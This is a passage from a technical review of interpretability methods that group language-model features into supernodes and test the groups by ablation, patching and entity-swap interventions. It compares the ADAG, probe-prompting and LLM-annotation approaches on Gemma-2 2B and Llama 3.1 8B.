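Clicking nodes to group them is easy, but deciding which ones belong together takes time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which uses a language model to do the grouping instead, reports that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. That is manageable for a handful of case studies, but not for all the graphs that users had generated on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 of them, which would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours to annotate at that rate.

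Ameisen and colleagues call their manual grouping of features into supernodes somewhat subjective and labour-intensive, and they think it probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and leave readers to judge. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder direction or by edges, but no automated method produced all the kinds of group that their claims required.

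Lindsey and colleagues similarly describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which stops a researcher from adjusting a group until the experiment works. A researcher could still choose, from several reasonable groupings, the one that gives the neatest account of the graph. The published examples are also ones the team selected as successes.

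A hand-built diagram also leaves out most of the graph. In 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma-2 2B, Patel and colleagues counted an average of 33.7 grouped features in 6.6 groups, or about five per group. The pruning threshold in their own comparison leaves roughly 585 features, so the human groups contain only about 6 percent as many. Many of the omitted features may be unimportant, but people deliberately leave out some that the model needs. In arithmetic prompts, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues often omit features that merely indicate that the prompt is a maths problem, which they consider necessary but boring. For this reason, they chose not to measure whether the parts shown in a diagram would be enough to produce the answer.

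## Algorithms that form the groups

To group features automatically, researchers need a measure of how similar two features are and a rule that turns similarities into groups. Three recent methods differ mainly in the evidence they use for similarity: a feature's causes and its effects on the output, its responses to a set of test prompts, or a written description of it.

### Comparing inputs and effects

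*ADAG*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, groups the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the same steps would work for transcoder features. It starts from a set of related prompts, such as questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. It builds an attribution graph for each prompt and keeps the neurons that contribute at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the top five outputs.

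On each prompt, a neuron with activity f then gets two lists of numbers, which together make up its *attribution profile*:

input attribution from token i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = f × ∂logitⱼ/∂f

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and each derivative gives the effect of a small change. The input list estimates how much of the neuron's activity comes from each prompt token, and the output list estimates how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely answer. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a neuron might get most of its activity from "Dallas" and mainly raise the score of "Austin". The calculation holds attention patterns fixed and treats the model's other nonlinear steps as constant multipliers.

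Researchers who group features by hand usually rely on the text that activates each feature and the tokens it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence is too local, since it covers only what happens around one token. They found that the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists (a) and of their output lists (b). It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

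similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If both values are zero, the similarity is zero. The final similarity is the average over all prompts where both neurons appear in the graph.

The harmonic mean is high only when both a and b are high, which keeps neurons with opposing effects apart. Suppose two neurons respond identically to "Dallas", so a = 1. One adds 1 to the score of "Austin", while the other subtracts 0.6 from "Austin" and adds 0.8 to "Oklahoma", so their output similarity is b = −0.6. The ordinary average of a and b is 0.2. The clustering step cannot use negative numbers, so one option is to rescale the average to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.6, whereas the harmonic mean is 0.

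| Pair of neurons | Inputs | Outputs | Average | Rescaled average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, opposite effects | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same inputs, partly opposing effects | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Same inputs, unrelated effects | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fairly similar in both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

This protection applies within each prompt but not across prompts. If two neurons have identical inputs and their output similarity is 0.8 on one prompt and −0.8 on another, they score 0.89 and 0, for an average of 0.44, and could still end up in the same group. Two neurons that never appear on the same prompt get a similarity of zero, however alike they are, which is a problem for concepts that have split into variants for different contexts.

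ADAG then applies *spectral clustering*, which treats the neurons as a network with links as strong as their similarities and looks for a division that cuts few strong links. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity, the method computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

and takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron k coordinates, and strongly linked neurons end up close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the neurons into k clusters around k centres. The researchers choose k by hand. They used 64 for the capitals questions, 20 for a set of prompts about medical advice and 256 for addition. Every neuron has to go into some cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

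Arora and colleagues scored how well the clusters met three goals: having similar sizes, grouping members that do similar things, and keeping members that oppose one another apart. Size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. An opposing pair is two members of the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs for every output. Each cell in the table gives the value for 16 clusters, then the value for 64.

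| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (the chosen method) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Average, negatives set to zero | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Rescaled average | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, L not normalised by D | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| k-means on joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
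| Ward clustering on joined profiles | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on joined profiles | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

The last three methods join all of a neuron's profiles into one long list and cluster the lists directly. They do much worse, with 10 to 20 percent of pairs opposing. Ordinary averages also keep opposing pairs to 1.5 percent or less, so most of the improvement seems to come from computing cosine similarities prompt by prompt, and the harmonic mean adds only a little. The silhouette scores of 0.07 and 0.19 are low, which suggests that the clusters overlap and that many neurons could belong to a different cluster.

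The separation by sign is visible in the results. Of the 64 clusters for the capitals questions, 17 have labels beginning with "not", such as "not[state capitals]", because their neurons suppress those answers.

A language model writes the labels. It describes the pattern in a cluster's average profile, and a second model predicts the profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight groups that researchers had already formed by hand for the Dallas prompt, the language model's descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The model had an advantage in this comparison because it could keep the best of 20 attempts according to the same score. The short labels are also unstable. One cluster is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one of the paper's lists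 and "state tokens" in another.

### Comparing responses to probe prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group the cross-layer transcoder features of Gemma-2 2B by where they are active on a few short test prompts, or *probes*. A single prompt often leaves a feature's role unclear. One feature in the Dallas graph is most active on the final "is", with an activity of 3.6, so it looks like a detector for that word. But on a probe containing "the capital city", its activity on "the" reaches about 63, so it more likely promotes the word "capital".

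The pipeline first selects the features that account for 95 percent of the influence on the output. A language model then picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probes with similar wording, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline measures each feature's activity at every token of every probe and records whether it peaks on a content word or a function word. The function words come from a fixed list of 87, including "is", "the" and "of".

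These measurements give each feature an *activation signature* of seven numbers. An ordered list of fixed rules then assigns each feature one of four roles, based on the first rule it satisfies.

| Order | Role | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector for one word | Peaks on only one token, and does so on at least 80% of probes |
| 2 | "Say X" | Peak on function words exceeds peak on content words by at least half the feature's maximum; confidence of at least 0.9 that it peaks on function words; layer 7 or later |
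| 3 | Relationship | Median of (peak − mean) / peak is below 0.45 |
| 4 | Concept (or, in layers 0 to 3, a fallback word detector) | Layer 3 or earlier, or at least half of its peaks on content words, or function-word lead below the level in rule 2 |
| 5 | None | Everything else, which the pipeline excludes |

The relationship rule selects features that are active across most of a probe. A feature with a peak of 10 qualifies if its mean is 6, which gives a value of 0.4, but not if its mean is 1, which gives 0.9.

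Each feature also gets a name. For detectors and concept features, this is the content word on which they are most active. For "say X" features, it is a content word within seven tokens of the feature's peak, found by searching forwards from "is" and backwards from "of" because the relevant noun is usually there. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The method excludes features whose role or name holds on fewer than 60 percent of the probes.

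This method lets a researcher trace every assignment to a particular threshold and change that threshold. The thresholds came from trial and error on pilot graphs. Moving each of the four main ones by 10 percent changed the role of at most 1.5 percent of features, so their exact values matter little. However, standard clustering of the same measurements suggests eight to thirteen types of feature instead of four.

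On the Dallas prompt, the pipeline placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". Birardi and Paulo compare this with a public diagram in which a person had pinned 21 features in five supernodes. Completeness was 0.83 for the pipeline's grouping and 0.70 for the person's. The replacement score, which is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through grouped features, was 0.53 for the pipeline's grouping and 0.30 for the person's.

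These two scores are weak evidence of the groups' quality because they depend only on which features are in any group. Shuffling the 458 features at random among the eight groups would leave both scores unchanged. The algorithm also used about 22 times as many features as the person did. Birardi and Paulo's swapping experiments are better evidence for the groups. Swapping one entity's features for another's redirected the answer far more often than swapping random features did.

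Naming by token can group features that have different meanings. A feature for Rhode Island gets the name "Island", so it would be grouped with any feature in the graph that has the same role and responds to the word "island" in general. The function-word list is specific to English, and on a French prompt the groups made no sense until the researchers added French function words.

### Comparing written descriptions

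Patel and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the transcoder features in a graph. The model first writes a short description of each feature, based on the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses and five passages that activate it. It then works from these descriptions in three phases.

1. It sees the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups for them, leaving out features that seem irrelevant.
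2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new one.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

The instructions cover many of the decisions that a researcher would otherwise make by hand. Features that represent a word, features that promote it, and suppressing features must go in separate groups. Grammar features usually stay ungrouped. The level of detail depends on the prompt, so for the Dallas question, features for several southern states may share a group while Texas features have their own.

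The pipeline costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of 585. At 60 cents each, annotating the 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would cost about $4,200, while doing it by hand would take a researcher at least 7,000 hours. Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. Another language model picked ten of the graphs for them to check, and they found two interesting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained groups about rivers, although the passage never mentions water.

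The evaluation of the groups used 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model wrote one description for each group, and two tests measured how well the description fitted. In *feature detection*, a model is given the group's description and ten feature descriptions and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In *text detection*, it is given ten passages and must pick the five that activate members of the group.

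| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

Both kinds of group are clearly better than random ones. The pipeline's large lead in feature detection means less than it seems to, because the pipeline forms its groups by matching descriptions, and a model taking the test also matches descriptions. People also use evidence that isn't in the descriptions. In the human-made "Michael Jordan" supernode that Ameisen and colleagues describe, one member responds more strongly to "synergy" than to the name. Such a member would score badly on a test like this even if it belonged in the group. Text detection uses the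 original passages, and on that test the human and automatic groups score about the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored 72.0 percent and the automatic groups 70.9 percent.

Patel and colleagues also checked whether the pipeline finds a step they already expected. They wrote 100 prompts of the Dallas type, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group named after the right state or country on 97 of them. On two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had left ungrouped. On the third, the pruned graph had no such feature.

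This is a strong result for a method that takes little compute, but the task suits the method. The language model that forms the groups sees the prompt and the top three predictions, and its training data presumably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Its instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, which reduces the risk that it names a group after the expected step without evidence from the features, but may not remove it. The count also includes any prompt with a matching group name, whether or not the group has the right members. Some of these are prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, so the presence of the group doesn't mean that Gemma completed both steps.

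The result may also depend on the units being grouped. On the same prompts, the pipeline grouped 60 percent of transcoder features but only 22 percent of MLP neurons. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons.

### Where the methods would disagree

None of the three papers compares its groups with those of the other two methods, but the methods would probably group some of the features described earlier differently. One example is the pair of look-alike features for green, one for colour names and one for hex codes. Patel and colleagues' pipeline could easily merge them, because their descriptions would be nearly the same. Probe prompts about grass would probably not separate them either. ADAG is more likely to separate them if its prompts include questions about hex codes, because the features would then contribute to different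 answers.

Probe prompting has particular trouble with features that suppress a word, because a signature records where a feature is active but not how it affects the output. A feature that is active just before "capital" and makes the word less likely could therefore be labelled "say capital" and grouped with features that make it more likely. ADAG directly penalises grouping features with opposite effects, and Patel and colleagues' pipeline can avoid doing so if the list of suppressed tokens makes the effect clear.

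ADAG is limited because its evidence comes only from the chosen prompts. It could group the "synergy" feature with the other Michael Jordan features if they had similar inputs and effects on those prompts. That would be right for that supernode but wouldn't show what the feature does elsewhere. The descriptions summarise a feature's behaviour over a wide range of text, but Patel and colleagues' pipeline doesn't use a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its links to other features. If the same "rabbit" feature were active both where Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme and where it writes the word, its description would be identical in both places.

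Researchers have proposed other measures for finding feature families in whole dictionaries. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for sets of decoder directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace. This could suit families like the character-count features, whose members can point in quite different directions and still lie on one curve. Fernandez-Boullon and Magarinos-Docampo (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represent each GPT-2 feature as a network of the tokens that appear together near its strongest activity. They found families for punctuation-heavy text and code-like templates that clustering by decoder direction had missed.

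### What a description score leaves out

A description score measures how well a label predicts which features or passages belong to a group. Scoring doesn't involve changing the model's activity, so a high score doesn't show that the group affects the answer. A group of comma features could score almost perfectly and contribute nothing to the answer "Austin". A high score also doesn't show that the group is complete, because a "starts with S" group that is missing the absorbed "short" feature would still fit its label.

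Patel and colleagues found that their groups scored 87 percent in feature detection on addition problems, but almost none identified a step in the arithmetic. They conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

ADAG's output scores come closer to measuring causes, because the profiles estimate each neuron's effect on the answer. But they estimate the effect of small changes with attention held fixed, while removing a whole group is a large change, and other parts of the model can respond to it. The labels also describe a cluster's behaviour over the whole set of prompts. The label "Hawaii Hilo" may fit its cluster on a question about Hilo, but setting that cluster to zero on the Dallas prompt left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5 percent.

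### Groups that recur across prompts

A more recent method uses causal tests as part of its search for groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) look for sets of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together. These *communities* are therefore more like feature families than supernodes.

They ran the model on ten million prompts and used gradients to find the five most influential neurons in each layer at the final token. They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together and compared that count with the number expected by chance. For example, two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1 percent of the prompts would appear together on about 1,000 prompts (1 percent of 1 percent of ten million), with a standard deviation of about 32. The researchers kept only pairs at least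 eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 joint appearances in this example.

The researchers then used the Leiden clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities, running it at six levels of detail because no single level suited every behaviour. Finally, they tested communities of up to 128 neurons on new prompts. A community passed on a prompt only if removing it changed the model's predictions substantially and removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers largely preserved them. For the second removal, they kept the few other neurons that rank among the most influential on more than 20 percent of all prompts.

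At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. Many communities do something simple, such as completing a common phrase. One community has six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues kept only these neurons in the six layers that contain them, removing any one made almost no difference, but removing all six severely disrupted the prediction. They call this "redundant voting". It closely resembles the eleven-feature toy case, although the six neurons are not equally strong.

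The other 90 percent of predictions may also contain such groups, because the method considers only the final token and its results depend on the prompts and the level of detail. It also assigns each neuron to only one community at each level, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

A removal test can show that a group matters without showing what it contributes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected twelve neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they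 carried information about the particular question.

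## Testing a group by intervening on it

Researchers test whether a group affects the answer by changing its activity and observing how the rest of the model responds. The result can depend on how they change it, as it did for Yavuz's twelve neurons.

### Changing every member at once

The usual method is to multiply the activity of every member by the same factor M. A factor of 0 ablates the group, 2 doubles it and −1 reverses its sign. For transcoder features, suppose that member i has activity aᵢ and adds the vector dᵢ to the output of an MLP layer for each unit of activity. The layer's new output is then

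new output = old output + (M − 1) × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ)

A factor of −1 therefore changes the output by twice as much as ablation does.

Cross-layer features complicate this because each one writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that running the model and adding the extra term at every layer along the way can count the same effect twice. Suppose that on some prompt, the layer 2 MLP writes 1 unit of "Texas", and the layer 3 MLP reads it and writes another 0.5. A layer 1 feature that has learned to reproduce both writes 1 unit at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, so doubling it should add 1.5 units. However, if a researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2 and lets the model continue, the layer 3 MLP writes an extra 0.5 in response. Adding the feature's 0.5 as well brings the total increase to 2 units, and over many layers the excess can become large.

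Their solution is *constrained patching*. The researcher chooses a range of layers, calculates the new MLP outputs for that range from the original run, and holds the MLPs at those values. In the example, the layer 3 MLP can no longer respond, so the total change is 1.5. Layers after the range respond normally, except that the researcher also holds the attention patterns at their original values.

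Constrained patching suppresses some real effects. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the intervention changes a feature in layer 3, the patching at least partly overwrites the consequences of that change in layers 4 and 5. The alternative, *iterative patching*, recalculates the features within the range layer by layer, so they can respond to the intervention, and inactive features can become active. This captures the indirect effects, but errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking an attribution graph because it isolates the connection they want to test.

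### What a confirmed prediction shows

Suppose an attribution graph shows group A exciting group B, B exciting group C, and C promoting the answer. A researcher inhibits A and finds that B's activity falls. With attention frozen, this result is almost guaranteed, because the intervention uses the same decoder directions for A, encoder directions for B and attention patterns that were used to calculate the edge from A to B. If the patching range ends at B's layer, the result has to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that they get the effect on B "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the answer change as expected.

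In the acronym example, inhibiting the "Digital" features weakens "say D_", but this means little. The more informative result is that inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakens "say DA_", the later group that combines the two letters.

A graph also implies that some parts of the computation should stay the same under an intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and its attribution graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened while the size paths stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, the last digit of 9+9. But the same explanation fails when the features for a number ending in 9 are reversed. The model answered 91, whereas 6+6 would suggest 92. The separation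 between the paths is well supported, but the graph can't predict the exact wrong answers.

Attribution graphs are also least reliable for knock-on effects. Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbances to the original model and to the simplified model that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about individual features were reasonably accurate in another test, in which the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, although those ablations covered only a short range of layers.

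Most published tests of supernodes are less demanding than this. They change several features together and check only whether other groups and the answer change in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues call their own validation "very coarse".

### Choosing the strength and the layers

Setting a group to zero often fails to change the answer, so researchers multiply its activity by a negative factor. When they add a group that wasn't active on the prompt, they often have to make it much more active than it normally is. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors ad hoc and suspect that large ones are necessary because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

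That is plausible, but using a negative factor also changes what the experiment tests. In the toy case, suppose a researcher has found only five of the eleven features. Ablating these five leaves a total of 6, the minimum needed, so the token still wins. Multiplying them by −1 gives 6 − 5 = 1, and the token loses. The token also loses if a single feature is multiplied by −5, since 10 − 5 = 5. A large enough negative factor therefore makes any one contributor look decisive. Such a result shows that the feature's direction can affect the answer, but not that the answer depended on the feature's normal activity.

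Group size causes a related problem. The group "say _A" has one feature, while "say D_" has six. Inhibiting "say _A" at a factor of −1 has only a minor effect on the score for "DAG", but at −5 the effect is clear. The effect at −1 is minor partly because the group is small and partly because "say _A" acts mainly through "say DA_". The same factor can therefore disturb the model by different amounts when applied to different groups, so a researcher who ranks groups by their effect at a fixed factor may partly be ranking them by size.

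The effect of an intervention also depends on which layers are patched. The "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mainly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. Extending the patching range should therefore increase the effect of intervening on these features up to a point, then reduce it once the clamped layers include the groups that pass the signal on. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers and reported the one that suppressed the answer most. This is a sensible way to find where a group acts, but picking the largest of many measurements tends to overstate the typical effect. A fair comparison with random groups would select their end layers in the same way.

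### Swapping one entity for another

Birardi and Paulo carried out the most thorough controlled test of this kind. They used the groups their probe-prompting method had formed in Gemma-2 2B to try to turn one answer into another. For example, to change the Texas answer to California's, they would suppress the Texas groups and amplify groups from the California prompt. By default, they added −2 times each source feature's original contribution (leaving it at −1 times its original value) and 20 times each target feature's.

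They left attention free to respond, so success is more impressive than in a frozen-attention test, where the setup forces some direct effects. But they added the features' outputs at each downstream layer, which seems to be the approach that can count effects twice. That shouldn't favor the labelled groups over the controls, which received the same treatment, but it makes the strengths hard to compare with those from constrained patching.

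Each prompt has three kinds of group, which for the prompts about capitals are the city in the question, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried swapping all seven combinations of the three, and when the default strength failed, they searched for a better one. They counted a swap as successful if a fairly lenient text match found the target answer in the next ten tokens.

One comparison used the Dallas prompt as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, because it was the only prompt with groups made by a person.

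| Features amplified for the Dallas target | Successful swaps | Features amplified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 of 49 | 4.0 |
| Top 10 by influence | 3 of 49 | 10 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 of 49 | 21 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 of 49 | 100 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 of 49 | 200 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 3.4 |

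Only the target groups differ in origin between rows. The source groups always came from the automatic method because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs, so the second row doesn't test human grouping on both sides. The last row is a random control according to the paper's main text, but is described in the appendix as the human features with their group labels shuffled. It is a weak control either way, because the shuffled sets had less than a third as much influence on the answer as the correctly labelled ones.

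The top 100 features are a better control. They are about as numerous as the features in the automatic groups and have roughly twice the influence, yet amplifying them succeeded on only 6 states. The comparison is still uneven, because the top-ranked features were all amplified together, while the labelled groups could succeed with any of seven combinations. In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo used the automatic labels to divide the top-ranked features into the same combinations, which raised the success rate of the top 200 from 2 percent of states to 82 percent. They rejected that version as unfair because the control used the labels. The result still suggests that the labels are useful mainly for deciding which influential features to amplify together, though some of the gain may come from having seven attempts.

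Results from a larger set of swaps help distinguish these explanations. The matched random sets below had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, but none from any group related to the concepts. The influence-matched sets contained just enough top-ranked features to equal the labelled groups' total influence.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups, best combination for each pair | Labelled groups, one fixed combination | Matched random | Influence-matched |
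|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The fixed combination is the best single choice for each task at the default strength, with no further search. Using it removes most of the advantage of repeated attempts, and the labelled groups still do far better than either control on the first three tasks. The evidence for the painters is weak, because the influence-matched test covered only 56 of those pairs and the labelled groups' lead on them (16.1 against 7.1 percent) was not statistically significant. Birardi and Paulo point out that a first name such as "Claude" has many associations besides painting, and that more of the computation in these graphs is in error terms.

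Adding more correctly labelled groups can make an intervention less likely to work. On the book task, amplifying the groups for the book and the author worked for 66.7 percent of pairs, but adding the character's group reduced this to 5.6 percent. For state capitals, success fell from 43.6 to 31.5 percent. This is probably because the extra groups represent what the model has read, while the others represent what it should say next.

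The number of features needed also varies. When the target was the founder of Facebook, Birardi and Paulo tried amplifying only the most influential 1, 3, 5 or 10 features, at strengths from 20 to 200. None of these attempts worked, but amplifying the full set of 67 features sometimes produced "Mark Zuckerberg", as expected if the answer depends on many small contributions. The human groups for Dallas, however, needed only about four features at a time.

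Some of the failures suggest that the groups' labels were inaccurate. A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. A swap from Windows to Oculus produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. The groups probably carried information about Kansas cities and about products, although Birardi and Paulo offered these explanations only after seeing the results. Checking only whether the original answer disappeared would have missed both problems.

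### Removing an answer is easier than replacing it

The random sets were good at removing the original answer. These figures are for the default strength, with all three kinds of group included:

| Task | Original answer removed: labelled | Original answer removed: random | Target answer produced: labelled | Target answer produced: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
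| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| First names of painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four tasks, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. (The two tables don't quite agree about random sets on state capitals. The earlier figure of 0.7 percent keeps the best of several attempts, so it should not be lower than 4.6 percent. Both are far below the results for labelled groups.)

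More interventions can remove the original answer than can produce a particular new one. Suppose the original answer has a score of 10, its closest competitor 8 and the target 4. Any disturbance that lowers the original by more than 2 and leaves the other scores unchanged will remove it. To produce the target, an intervention has to make it score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, which requires features that specifically promote it.

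Birardi and Paulo argue that targeting an answer requires specificity, while any set that covers the features supporting the source answer will suppress it, whatever else those features represent. Coverage can't fully explain the effect of the random sets, which they drew from outside the relevant groups. General disruption seems more likely. On three of the tasks, the random interventions lowered the scores of both the original and the target answer, without the target overtaking the original, for 34 to 39 percent of pairs. The labelled groups did this for less than 10 percent of pairs when they could use their best combination. High strengths can also derail the text. At a strength of 20, even some labelled swaps produced text that began with a fragment of computer code, whereas the successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9.

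Patel and colleagues ran a simpler test. They took the intermediate-step groups from their capitals prompts, such as Texas, and used constrained patching to zero or double them. Zeroing reduced the probability of the correct answer, and doubling increased it. The increase is stronger evidence, because a general disruption would be unlikely to favor the correct answer. It also occurred on prompts the model had answered wrongly, which suggests that the model often had the right intermediate information but gave it too little weight. Swapping in the group for another state or country would be a stricter test, because it would show whether each group carries the identity of the place or just helps with questions about capitals in general.

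### Redundancy between groups

*ADAG* tested its clusters of neurons one at a time. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 percent. The paper lists the effect of setting each of 25 clusters to zero:

| Cluster set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | at most 0.2% | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
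| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | Texas 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Texas 1.2% |
| Each of the other 21 | 94.1% to 96.9% | Texas or "The", at most 2.8% |

The first two clusters have large effects that fit their labels. Without the first, the model names the state instead of its capital, as if it had completed only one of the two steps. Removing the same cluster on a question whose answer is Sacramento makes "California" the top answer, at 87.1 percent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster makes the model less certain which state the question is about. The fourth cluster normally suppresses southern capitals, so it makes sense that "Austin" becomes slightly more likely without it. The paper also finds that scaling single clusters can change how often the model gives harmful medical advice, so large effects are not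 limited to factual questions.

These ablations only set neurons to zero, and most barely changed the answer. So in Birardi and Paulo's random controls, the strong amplification may have contributed more than the suppression to the frequent loss of the original answer, though the models and units differ.

The 21 clusters with little effect are harder to interpret. Many are probably irrelevant, since their labels concern places such as Hawaii or Iowa. But a cluster can also have no effect because other clusters produce the same result. In the toy case, suppose an algorithm divides the eleven features into groups of five, three and three. If any one group is removed, at least six features remain and the token still wins. A researcher who tested one group at a time would conclude that none mattered, even though removing any two changes the answer. Grouping has reduced the number of parts from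 eleven to three, but the answer is still overdetermined.

Something similar may be happening with the clusters that do have effects. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, "Austin" still has a probability of 52.7 percent, so other parts of the model must also be raising its probability. These could be other clusters, or neurons too weak to be included in the graph. On the Sacramento question, removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left the correct answer at 89.1 percent, compared with about 94 percent for many of the clusters that had little effect. Either that cluster matters less than the "Dallas Texas" cluster, or other parts of the model duplicate more of its effect.

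Removing clusters together can distinguish a redundant cluster from an irrelevant one, which removing them one at a time can't do. With 25 clusters, testing every pair takes 300 runs, which is manageable, but testing every combination would take more than 33 million.

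## When a group behaves as one causal variable

A group behaves as one variable only if different ways of setting it to the same value have the same effect on the rest of the coarse model. The usual supernode experiment multiplies the activity of every member by the same factor. A researcher could raise the group's total by the same amount in other ways, for example by raising three members a lot and lowering three others a little, or by putting the whole change on one feature. If these methods give different results, "doubling the Texas group" doesn't fully describe an experiment, and the arrow from that group to the next has no definite strength.

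### The consistency requirement

*Causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarser one, makes this idea exact. Let τ map each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. In the eleven-feature vote, τ replaces the eleven feature values with the number of active features, G, and keeps the answer, Y.

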